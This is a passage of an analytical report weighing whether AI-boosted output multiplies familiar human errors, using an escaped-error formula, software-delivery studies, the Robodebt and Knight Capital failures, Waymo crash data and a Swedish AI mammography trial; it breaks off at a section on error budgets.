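# Does AI-driven productivity multiply the errors human workers already make? The evidence and the arguments

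## What the claim says and how errors are counted

AI systems now draft documents, analyse data and write computer programs, and people who use them usually get more work done. People also make mistakes, at rates that employers have long tolerated or built checks around. The worry is that a worker who produces twice as much, with the same number of mistakes per unit of work, will make twice as many mistakes. On this view, AI can do damage by increasing the number of errors people already make, even if it introduces no new kinds of error.

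Software development is the easiest place to test the idea, because software projects record who submitted nearly every piece of work, who checked it, and whether somebody later had to undo it. Many programmers now work with coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run tests and submit finished work themselves. Earlier tools only suggested the next few lines of code.

The claim has two parts, and either could be true without the other. The first is that work done with AI contains the same kinds of error as work done without it, and the second is that it contains more of them. CodeRabbit, a firm that sells code-review tools, asserts both in *Our new report* (2025). The programmer Mario Zechner is mostly concerned with quantity. In *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (2026), he concedes that people err too. But he argues that a person can write only so much code in a day, which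 limits the errors one person can add to a project, while a fleet of agents has no such limit.

The kinds of errors AI makes can still affect how many go undetected, because teams built their tests and review habits around the mistakes people make. Those checks should still catch about the same share of errors if AI makes the same kinds of mistakes, but if it makes different ones, more could go undetected even when each piece of work contains no more errors than before.

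### How a change reaches users

A software project keeps its files in a repository, a shared store that preserves past versions. A programmer usually works on a branch, a parallel version that leaves the main one untouched, and saves edits there as commits. Each commit records its author, its time and an identifier that lets anyone find it and undo it. When the branch is ready, the programmer opens a pull request, which proposes adding the edits to the project. Below, "change" means either a commit or a pull request.

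Automated systems then build the program and run its tests (continuous integration), and a colleague reads the edits and asks for corrections. On GitHub, a widely used host for software projects, an owner can protect the main branch so that nobody can merge a change into the program until the required tests pass and the required reviewers approve. The team then releases, or deploys, the merged code to its users. A release that takes the service down or corrupts data causes an incident, and the quickest remedy is often a revert, a new change that undoes the faulty one.

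*Defect Escape Analysis* (Vandermark, 2003), written at IBM, calls a defect that the test team missed and customers found an "escape", and notes that defects cost less the earlier a team finds them. In this report, an escaped error is any error that review and testing miss and that reaches users.

Some errors are fixed before they reach the commit history. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the working sessions behind a codebase written entirely by AI. In 15 of 105 episodes of code generation (14.3%), the AI introduced an error that was fixed before any commit. Eight of these were mistakes in the tests, four were mistakes in the program itself, and three were correct changes that left an existing test out of date. Published error rates based on commit history leave out such errors, as well as the ones human programmers fix before committing.

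### The arithmetic

Three quantities fix the number of errors that reach users in a given period. Let N be the number of changes, e the average number of errors per change, and d the share of those errors that the team catches before release. Then:

**escaped errors = N × e × (1 − d)**

If a team submits 1,000 changes with 5 errors in every 100, it makes 50 errors. If review and testing catch 80% of them, 10 escape. The table shows what happens when the same team doubles its output.

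| Situation | Changes (N) | Errors per 100 changes (e) | Share caught (d) | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 5 | 80% | 10 |
| Output doubles | 2,000 | 5 | 80% | 20 |
| Output doubles, checking slips | 2,000 | 5 | 60% | 40 |
| Output doubles, errors per change halve | 2,000 | 2.5 | 80% | 10 |

When d falls by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, the share of errors missed doubles, from 20% to 40%, and the formula multiplies by that share. When checking is very good, a much smaller drop has the same effect. A team that goes from catching 99% of its errors to catching 98% also doubles the share it misses.

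Engineers call d defect removal efficiency. In *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, Jones (2021) put the US average at about 85% in 2011 and the best projects above 99%. He argued that testing alone cannot reach high levels, and that a project needs inspections and static analysis (programs that examine code without running it) to pass 95%. These figures are old and describe human-written software, but they show how much room there is for improvement. A team that went from 85% to 99% would cut the share of errors it misses from 15% to 1%, and could then ship fifteen times as many changes without letting more errors through.

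That last calculation generalizes. The escaped-error rate per change, r, is e × (1 − d), which is 1 in 100 for the team in the table. Before AI, N × r errors escape. If output grows m-fold and the rate becomes r′, m × N × r′ escape. These counts are equal when r′ = r/m. To keep the number of escaped errors constant, a team that doubles its output must halve its escaped-error rate, and a team that multiplies output by ten must cut the rate to a tenth. The team in the table could offset a doubling of output by making 2.5 errors per 100 changes, by catching 90% of errors, or by making smaller improvements in both.

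Angel (2026), in *Superhuman AI coding still makes software worse*, bases a pessimistic conclusion on a shorter version of the formula, changes multiplied by defects per change. Suppose one human change in ten causes a problem, while AI causes a problem in one change in twenty but submits ten times as many changes. The team then gets five times as many bugs, even though the AI's error rate is half the human rate. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the numbers chosen. If AI caused a problem in only one change in a hundred, the number of bugs would stay the same. Angel also cites survey figures from DX, a company that measures developer productivity, in which the share of defective changes ranges from 5% to over 30% across human teams. Such a wide range among people suggests that a large improvement in the rate is possible, but it would take measurement to show whether it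 has happened.

A count of errors also doesn't measure harm, because a misspelt label and a deleted customer database each count as one. Measuring harm requires multiplying the count by the average cost of an error. *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, includes a calculator that does this for outages by multiplying deployments, failure rate, hours to recover and cost per hour. In its sample case, a firm goes from 50 deployments a year to 56, and the failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. Deployments therefore grow by 12% and failures by 34%. At four hours per failure and $100,000 per hour, the annual cost rises from $1 million to $1.344 million. DORA chose these figures for illustration, and the result depends on them. If recovery time also fell from four hours to two, the annual cost would drop to $672,000, even though failures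 would still be up by 34%.

All of this is true by definition, so it cannot show whether AI makes software better or worse. The dispute is about how the terms change together. Reviewers may give each change less attention when there are more of them, so a rise in N would lower d. AI may also help with the checking, which would raise d. The effect may differ between organisations. DORA describes AI as an "amplifier" that magnifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. If so, d might hold steady in one firm and fall sharply in another, and an average of the two would not accurately describe either firm.

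### Three readings of the claim

People who say that AI multiplies errors can mean three things of very different strength.

- **Weak:** the number of escaped errors rises at all. This holds whenever the escaped-error rate falls by less than the break-even rule demands.
- **Proportional:** the number rises in line with output. The rate per change stays the same, and twice the work brings twice the errors.
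- **Strong:** the number rises faster than output. The rate per change itself gets worse.

Angel's example of the careful AI supports only the weak reading, because errors grow fivefold while output grows tenfold. The second row of the table shows the proportional case, the third shows the strong case, and in the last row the claim is false on every reading.

The right response depends on which reading is true. Under the weak reading, each piece of work may be better than before, and a firm might reasonably accept more errors in total in exchange for much more software. Under the strong reading, the work has become worse, and the extra output hides part of the decline.

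The distinction also helps in reading published results, which tend to report rates. Stephens (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises a survey in which people who used AI more reported both higher throughput (more changes delivered) and higher instability. DORA's instability measures are ratios of troubled deployments to all deployments. If throughput and instability both rose, failures must have grown faster than deployments, which is the strong reading. But the survey relied on respondents' own accounts of their teams, and it found a correlation across people rather than counting failures.

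### Errors per what?

Every error rate has a denominator, and changing it can turn a verdict round. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) gave several models the same 4,442 programming tasks and ran a static-analysis tool over the results. OpenCoder-8B, a small model, had 32.45 findings per 1,000 lines of code, against 19.48 for Claude Sonnet 4, which looks like a clear win for Claude. Per task solved, however, OpenCoder-8B had 1.45 findings and Claude 2.11. Claude had written about three times as much code, so its findings were spread thinner and there were more of them. (Both models are old now; the arithmetic is not.)

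About 92% of Claude's findings were "code smells", matters of style and structure that may never affect a user. The reversal remains if we count only what the tool classed as bugs. Claude had fewer bugs per 1,000 lines (1.14 against 2.05) but more in total over the same tasks (423 against 247).

Lines of code are also a poor denominator because longer programs can have fewer warnings per line without being better written. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) sorted programming problems by difficulty and found that OpenAI's o3 drew 52 warnings per 100 lines on easy problems and 27 on hard ones. The rate probably falls because harder problems take longer programs, and some warnings occur about once per program whatever its length. The paper cautions that its size-adjusted structural measures do not replace the raw ones.

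The measured productivity gain, and therefore the break-even point, also depends on the unit. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) studied open repositories after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. In projects whose main language Copilot supported, lines added rose by 17.7% but pull requests rose by only 4.3%. To keep the total number of errors constant, errors per line would have to fall by 15%, or errors per pull request by 4%.

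Figures from real companies show the same problem. In 2025, Faros, which sells engineering analytics, compared teams' periods of low and high AI use, using data from more than 10,000 developers. With high use, developers merged 98% more pull requests, the average pull request was 154% larger, and bugs per developer rose by 9%. Faros presented this as a decline in quality, but its figures imply that bugs fell by about 45% per pull request and by nearly 80% per line. These rates are rough because Faros calculated each percentage separately. Still, the 2025 data fit the weak reading and contradict the strong one.

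Averages can also mislead. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash*, the 2026 successor, reports that monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%. If both figures described the same body of work, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, yet the report says that throughput rose. Perhaps the averages give heavy weight to teams with few pull requests, where one extra incident changes the ratio a lot. The report's percentages therefore can't be reliably multiplied together.

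A failure rate per release also depends on how many changes each release contains. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, defines the change fail rate as the share of deployments that need immediate intervention. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of causing a failure, independently of the others. A release with 10 changes then has a 9.6% chance of failing, and one with 20 has an 18.2% chance. A team that keeps releasing weekly but doubles its output from 10 changes to 20 would therefore see its fail rate nearly double, even though each change is no more likely to cause a failure.

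Harvey also warns against combining figures from different teams, and an invented example shows why. A firm makes 100 changes a year to its payment system, of which 10 fail, and 100 to its internal tools, of which 2 fail. Its overall failure rate is 6%. AI then lets it make 900 changes a year to the tools, of which 18 fail, while the payment figures stay the same. The overall rate drops to 2.8%, so a manager could claim that quality has more than doubled, even though neither system has become more reliable and failures have risen from 12 a year to 28.

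For users, the natural measure is the number of errors each user encounters. If the extra output consists of new products with their own customers, each customer may encounter no more errors than before, even if the total number rises. Each user may encounter more if all the extra output goes into one program that everyone already depends on.

Errors are hard to count, whatever they are divided by. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) note that a team can count only the defects it detects, so it has to estimate d by dividing the defects it found before release by all those found before and after. The estimate keeps falling as users report more defects. Users have had little time to find the defects in code released last month, and AI wrote a larger share of recent code than of old code, so a comparison that ignores age will make AI look better than it is.

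## The case that AI multiplies existing errors

People who expect AI to multiply mistakes have made their case piecemeal, in essays, company reports and engineers' complaints. The strongest version has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI models learn from human work, so they reproduce its faults.
2. People who use AI produce much more work than before.
3. The human capacity to check that work grows slowly.
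4. Each person understands less of the work they release.
5. Familiar faults therefore reach users in larger numbers.

If models make the same kinds of mistakes as people at about the same rate, extra output alone is enough to make the proportional reading true. Slow checking and poor understanding then lower d, which leads to the strong reading. As Angel's example showed, the argument holds even if AI is no worse than people.

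### Who makes the argument

In *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, a post it sponsored on the programmers' website Stack Overflow, CodeRabbit argues that models inherit human faults. Developers train a model to predict the next piece of text in large amounts of existing code, including many insecure projects. That code doesn't include the customer's own project. An agent that works alone for hours also builds on its early mistakes.

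CodeRabbit offers this explanation but does not test it. Companies also do more than train these models to imitate human code. They train them further on tasks with automatic tests and reward code that passes, so a model can end up making fewer mistakes than the people it learned from. Ignorance of the customer's project is also a poor example of an inherited fault. It leads to mistakes that a new recruit might make but an employee of ten years would not, so some AI errors may be unfamiliar to the team that has to catch them.

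The premise about output has wider support, and some employers now reward output directly. Orosz (2026) reports in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* that Uber engineers who use agents on at least 20 days a month submit 52% more pull requests than those who use AI less, though busy engineers may simply use AI more. Uber's account of the benefits did not mention quality. At Meta, managers consider how much each engineer uses AI when they rate performance. Such pressure gives engineers a reason to submit more work but little reason to check it more carefully.

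Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to keep up without anyone planning for it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents have made writing fast, but people still read at the same speed. Osmani's extreme example is Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who runs 20 to 30 agents at once, submits about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing them. Chen writes detailed plans in advance and uses an automated gate to check the code before it merges. Osmani considers this approach rational for someone who works alone, but expects trouble if a team with many users copies it.

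Osmani also describes how understanding gets lost. An agent weighs alternatives as it writes, but the tool usually discards that reasoning, so the reviewer has to work out what the change was for. He cites *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026), a study of 1,154 online posts, in which one developer complained of being the first person ever to look at the code they were reviewing.

In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport describes a senior engineer in Silicon Valley whose AI-written features crashed his company's product twice. The engineer struggled to understand code he had not written, and it was easy to skip that effort when everyone was trying to go faster. One of Newport's readers replied that even a fix they had reviewed for several days, written by Claude, was hard to explain. It had passed a strict review by colleagues, but a week later the reader could barely explain it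 to a manager. Even careful review may not give someone the understanding that comes from writing the code. These two anecdotes don't show how common the problem is, and other readers reported AI-written software that had run for months without unusual trouble.

Orosz believes product quality is already falling. His opening example is a bug on the Claude website, where the page loaded in two stages and the second stage erased anything the customer had begun to type. The bug affected every paying customer, and programmers were making basic mistakes of this kind long before AI. Orosz infers that AI probably wrote the faulty code, since it wrote about 80% of Anthropic's code at the time, but he does not prove that it did.

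Some of those who make the argument, including CodeRabbit and Faros, sell tools to managers worried about the problem. Orosz also cites the chief technology officer of Sentry, whose Seer product reviews code. Others make the argument against their own commercial interest. Dax Raad runs OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, and he has warned that agents lower teams' standards for what they release. Google sells AI coding tools, yet its DORA programme has published the survey that links AI use to instability. Osmani accepts that checking has become the bottleneck, but he has agents sort incoming pull requests by risk and is more optimistic about agents than ever.

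The idea that a machine can turn a tolerable human error into a large one is older than generative AI. Official investigators have documented two cases in detail, one in a government department and one on the stock market.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for the Australian government's scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, which ran from 2015 to 2019. Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, which recipients reported to the Department of Human Services. Employers reported pay to the tax office, often as a single annual figure. The department had compared the two sets of records since 2004. Glenn (2017), the Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that the comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and that staff investigated the roughly 20,000 with the highest risk.

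Under the old procedure, a discrepancy was only a reason to look further. A compliance officer read the file, asked the recipient for an explanation and, if that failed, required the employer to supply exact pay records. In limited circumstances, officers used income averaging, which means dividing a total evenly among the fortnights it covers. Often the recipient had first agreed that the result matched their real earnings. This account comes from the later Royal Commission into the scheme, whose overview appears at length in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

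Averaging fails when earnings are uneven. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her annual pay of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight. An official who trusts the average will conclude that she hid $500 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits and owes money back.

The department wanted to clear its backlog. In a November 2014 email that appears in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an official wrote that 260,000 people had discrepancies for a single year and that the department could do about 30,000 reviews. She proposed calculating debts from tax data without asking employers to verify it.

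Under the new scheme, the recipient had to disprove the debt. The department sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the tax office's figure online. If the person did not reply, or left gaps, the system averaged the figure and raised a debt. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact, so the Royal Commission thought it predictable that most cases would end in averaging. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaged earnings to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

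The department planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, 39 times the old annual number. In September 2016 it went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, matching the number of reviews it used to do in a year. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) gives the actual number of reviews for each phase of the scheme. These total about 1.15 million, which would have taken officers 57 years at the old pace.

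The Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". The law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, and staff at the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014 that income averaging was inconsistent with this. The Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the method broke social security law. The government later cancelled the debts that relied on it and repaid the money. A Senate committee estimated in *Accountability and justice* that the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people.

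Robodebt almost certainly raised the rate of error per case, as well as applying a familiar shortcut on a larger scale. Officers had used averaging alongside other checks, which the scheme dropped. They had also picked the discrepancies most likely to be real debts, while the scheme took on the rest, which were more likely to have an innocent explanation. Error rates could rise in the same way wherever automation makes it practical to do work that people used to skip.

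About 20% of the people the department contacted turned out to have no debt, which was similar to the share under the old process. Glenn pointed out that this was not an error rate, because it left out people who never replied and had a false debt raised against them, and people who owed something but much less than the system calculated. In five complaints he listed, two debts fell to zero on review and the other three fell by about four-fifths. Complaints are not a random sample, but the department had not modelled how many debts were too high or too low. Glenn's more reassuring conclusions deserve caution, because the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled his office during the investigation.

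Computers were not the only cause of the increase. From July 2015, before the online system existed, staff applied the new approach by hand and processed 100,000 discrepancies in about a year, five times the old number. Much of that gain must have come from no longer asking employers for records. A software team that stopped reviewing its changes would also speed up, with or without AI.

### Knight Capital

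Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million after a technician failed to copy new software to one server. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how this happened.

Knight's automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones where necessary and sent them to exchanges. The router's servers still held an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was meant to stop Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

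In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight began installing it on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and the technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

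Starting at about 8:01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, and Power Peg started running on those as well.

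In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, almost 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle SEC charges (SEC, 2013).

The SEC warned that, without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

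The cost of an uncaught mistake grew at Knight, even though its staff made only a handful of mistakes, no more than before. A technician who forgets a step usually causes a small problem, but this one caused a loss of about $10 million a minute.

### People as monitors

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. Their monitoring tool could not stop the orders, sent no automatic alerts and did not display the account's limit, so someone had to watch the screen, remember the limit and decide to act. The tool's figures also lagged when trading was heavy.

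The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this predicament in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but they leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator usually still has to check that the machine is working and take over when it fails.

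People are badly suited to both monitoring and taking over. Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice, and because an operator who has not been running the process doesn't have its current state in mind. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

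Her description of the operator fits the engineer who approves an agent's work because it looks reasonable. Newport's reader, who could no longer explain a fix after days of study, faced something like the problem of taking over. The research on vigilance also implies that if models make fewer mistakes, reviewers will go longer between finding them and may pay less attention, so a fall in d could offset some of the improvement in e.

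The comparison is limited because a plant operator has to react while the process is running, whereas a code reviewer has time to run the code, ask for changes or reject it. Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly when reviewers have too much work to take that time, or when an agent acts directly on a live system.

### How far the two cases carry over

Robodebt and Knight both support the premise that systems can produce output faster than people can check it, and they give some support to the premise about understanding. Glenn found that the department's service staff often could not explain how the system had calculated a debt, and Knight's engineers made their problem worse because they did not know what the old code would do. But people designed and wrote both systems, so an organisation can fail to understand its own software even without AI.

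Neither system learned from human work, so neither case tests whether models inherit human faults. The cases also can't show whether AI makes few enough mistakes per change to offset the extra output. Officials chose to apply averaging to people with irregular earnings, and more accurate software would not have made that rule lawful.

Both systems also applied fixed rules, whereas an AI model may handle one request well and a nearly identical one badly. A fixed rule repeats its error in every case that fits. But people can inspect it in advance, which is why the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments make such rules available to independent experts. Once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could also cancel all the debts that relied on it. An AI model's mistake is less likely to recur in every piece of work, so a single mistake should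 do less damage. However, its mistakes are harder to correct, because there is no single rule to withdraw and somebody has to find each error separately.

Released software usually lacks that variation because it applies fixed rules, whoever wrote it. It can therefore repeat a fault for every user who triggers it. If AI lets a team release software more often, the team takes that risk more often.

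The size of the risk depends on the controls. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have caught the missed server, and criticised Knight for having no way to halt the router when it malfunctioned. A team that requires a second person's approval, runs its tests and can quickly revert a release has protections that Knight lacked. Both cases are well documented because they went so badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often faster work leads to more harm.

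## The case that AI reduces errors or makes them cheap to fix

AI can increase output without letting more errors through if errors per change fall far enough, or if teams catch a large enough share of them. Someone who expects AI to make work more reliable can therefore accept most of the opposing case, including that models make mistakes, output is growing, and people read no faster than they used to. Defenders of AI also argue that the errors people miss can be easy to fix. Where every copy of a system runs the same software, one correction can remove a fault from all of them. An error that takes five minutes to undo may also be acceptable in work that nobody would otherwise have done.

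The best measurements come from driving and medicine, where researchers can count injuries and tumours and compare the results with a long human record.

### Error rates can fall faster than output grows

Waymo runs taxis without human drivers in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles. Waymo puts their rate of injury crashes at 0.67 per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At those rates, the taxis had about 180 injury crashes over that distance, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The figures include every injury crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever caused it.

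Under the break-even rule, a worker whose error rate fell that far could produce 5.6 times as much without making more errors. A team that doubled its output would therefore make fewer errors than before, but the team in Angel's example, with ten times the output, would still make 78% more.

The comparison depends on the human crash rate, which Waymo calculated from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive, both for the counties where it operates. It included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways, where its cars had done little driving. Police never learn of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raised the human rate to include them. Crashes are also more common in dense districts, so Waymo weighted each district's human crash rate by that district's share of the company's own mileage.

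Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo made no such correction for crashes in which an airbag went off, and its rate for those was also lower, by 82%. Driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people for a collision to injure, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out about similar research. The airbag figures help with this problem because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board.

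The comparison is with people as they actually drive, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with an alert driver in a modern car. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly addresses this. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for human drivers in general, and 90% lower than those for people in cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

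The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside research group that American insurers fund, reached a similar result in a study summarised in its article *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study used crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The advantage varied widely by city. It was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo did 4% worse, though on little mileage.

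*Rise of the machines* found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Front-to-rear collisions make up 88 of the roughly 180 injury crashes in Waymo's own data. If most of those involved another vehicle hitting a Waymo from behind, as seems likely, other people's mistakes account for much of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars still have.

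Waymo's estimate of its total benefit goes further than these data allow. In a September 2026 statement, the company claimed that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, which assumes that every ride replaced the same distance of human driving. Waymo also argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. That threshold is wrong, because an 82% fall in the rate does not correspond to an 82% rise in mileage. The effect depends on what each ride replaces. Waymo could drive 5.6 miles for every mile of human driving it replaces without increasing crashes, but a ride that replaces a train journey or an evening at home probably adds some risk, even if the driving is very safe.

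In software, too, an agent can reduce the number of errors by writing a change that a person would otherwise have written, or by fixing an existing fault. Any other change it writes can only add errors, however careful the agent is.

Waymo's record shows that a machine can have a much lower error rate than people, but it doesn't show whether coding agents do. Waymo's engineers have worked on one task since 2009, and their cars can ask a person for help in a confusing situation, whereas a coding agent may get a different kind of task every hour. In the 2025 Faros figures, which are more directly relevant, bugs per pull request fell, but not quite enough to offset the extra output.

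### Checking can become cheaper too

Breast screening is a good test of whether AI can help people check, because the job consists entirely of checking. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and the great majority of women screened are healthy.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the full results of MASAI, a Swedish trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the AI group, an AI system first estimated the risk, then sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. It also marked suspicious areas.

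Radiologists working with AI found 80.5% of the cancers in their group at screening, compared with 73.8% for those working without it. In each group, about 1.5% of the women without cancer had false alarms. In an interim analysis in 2023, the AI group had needed 44% less reading. Sending every image to a single reader would have halved the work, so the system must have sent the great majority of images to one person.

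The trial mainly tested whether that saving in work would lead to more missed cancers. Over the next two years, doctors diagnosed 82 cancers between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI saves a lot of work without a large rise in misses, but weak evidence that it reduces them.

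Missing fewer cancers explains only part of the improvement from 73.8% to 80.5%. The two groups were almost the same size, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group (420 against 355). Radiologists found 76 more at screening, while only 11 fewer turned up afterwards. If the only difference had been finding those 11 cancers at screening instead of later, the share found at screening would have risen to about 77%. That accounts for a little under half of the gain, and the rest came from finding extra cancers.

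Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, in which case finding them early is a real benefit. Others might never have caused harm. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel argues that the benefit is probably real, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

A clinic could also use the saved time to screen more women. With 44% less reading per woman, the same radiologists could cover about 1.8 times as many. If the rate of cancers found between screenings stayed at 1.55 per 1,000 women, the total number of these cancers would rise by 57%. AI would then have multiplied the misses in the weak sense. But the original patients would be at no greater risk, and some of the women added would learn early of a cancer that nobody would otherwise have looked for.

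The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of X-ray machine and fairly experienced radiologists, so its results may not carry over to other settings without further work. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms from past screenings. They calculated that using it in place of the second reader would cut reading time by 32% and raise cancer detection by 17.7%. When they ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data differed enough from the old data that they had to reset the score at which it flags a case. A clinic that skipped this step could miss more cancers, or alarm more healthy women, without knowing it.

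Osmani has agents sort pull requests by risk so that, as in the Swedish trial, people focus on the cases where they are most likely to find a problem. Formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification, could mean that people don't have to read some of the code. But a model that reviews code from the same or a similar model may have the blind spot that produced the error, whereas the mammography system had no part in causing the tumours it looked for.

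### One correction can repair a fault everywhere

People learn from mistakes individually. A driver who misreads a temporary road sign may never do it again, but millions of other drivers could still make the same mistake. All of Waymo's cars run the same driving software, so an engineer can correct a fault for the whole fleet.

Two recalls that Waymo filed on the same day in November 2026 give the argument mixed support. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's entire fleet. For a fault of this kind, a recall means a software update rather than a visit to a garage.

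An update can reach 4,488 Waymo cars more reliably than a training course could reach as many human drivers. One recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something briefly obstructed the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

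The other recall concerned cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. California had already barred the cars from freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles did so on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. After the ban, Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city that had them, its second freeway pause of the year. It said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

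Waymo had known about this kind of fault for months. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a June recall that followed several cases of cars driving past ramp closures into construction sites. Waymo has had a similar problem with school buses. It updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, but Claims Journal reports that most of the violations now under federal investigation happened after that update.

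A shared fix is therefore an advantage only if it works. When a car misses an officer's signal, the cause may be narrow enough for engineers to find and test. But closed lanes vary in their cones, barriers, signs and parked trucks, so an update that handles the known cases may fail on the next one, leaving the fault in every car in the fleet.

Central control is useful even when engineers have no fix, because the operator can stop the risky activity. Waymo took its cars off freeways nationwide within about a week of California's order. The disruption was limited because Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Knight Capital, by contrast, had no way to halt its router and made the fault worse while looking for it.

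An online service is much like Waymo's fleet, in that one revert can remove a fault for every user. The argument is weaker for mistakes that an AI model has scattered through a codebase in slightly different forms. But the team can make such mistakes less likely in future work by adding a test or a line to its agents' standing instructions, which is much easier than changing the habits of a hundred programmers.

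### Error budgets

Site reliability engineering, which Google developed for running large online services, treats some failure as acceptable. Each gain in reliability tends to cost more than the last, and beyond some point users barely notice the improvement because their own phones and connections fail more often than the service does.

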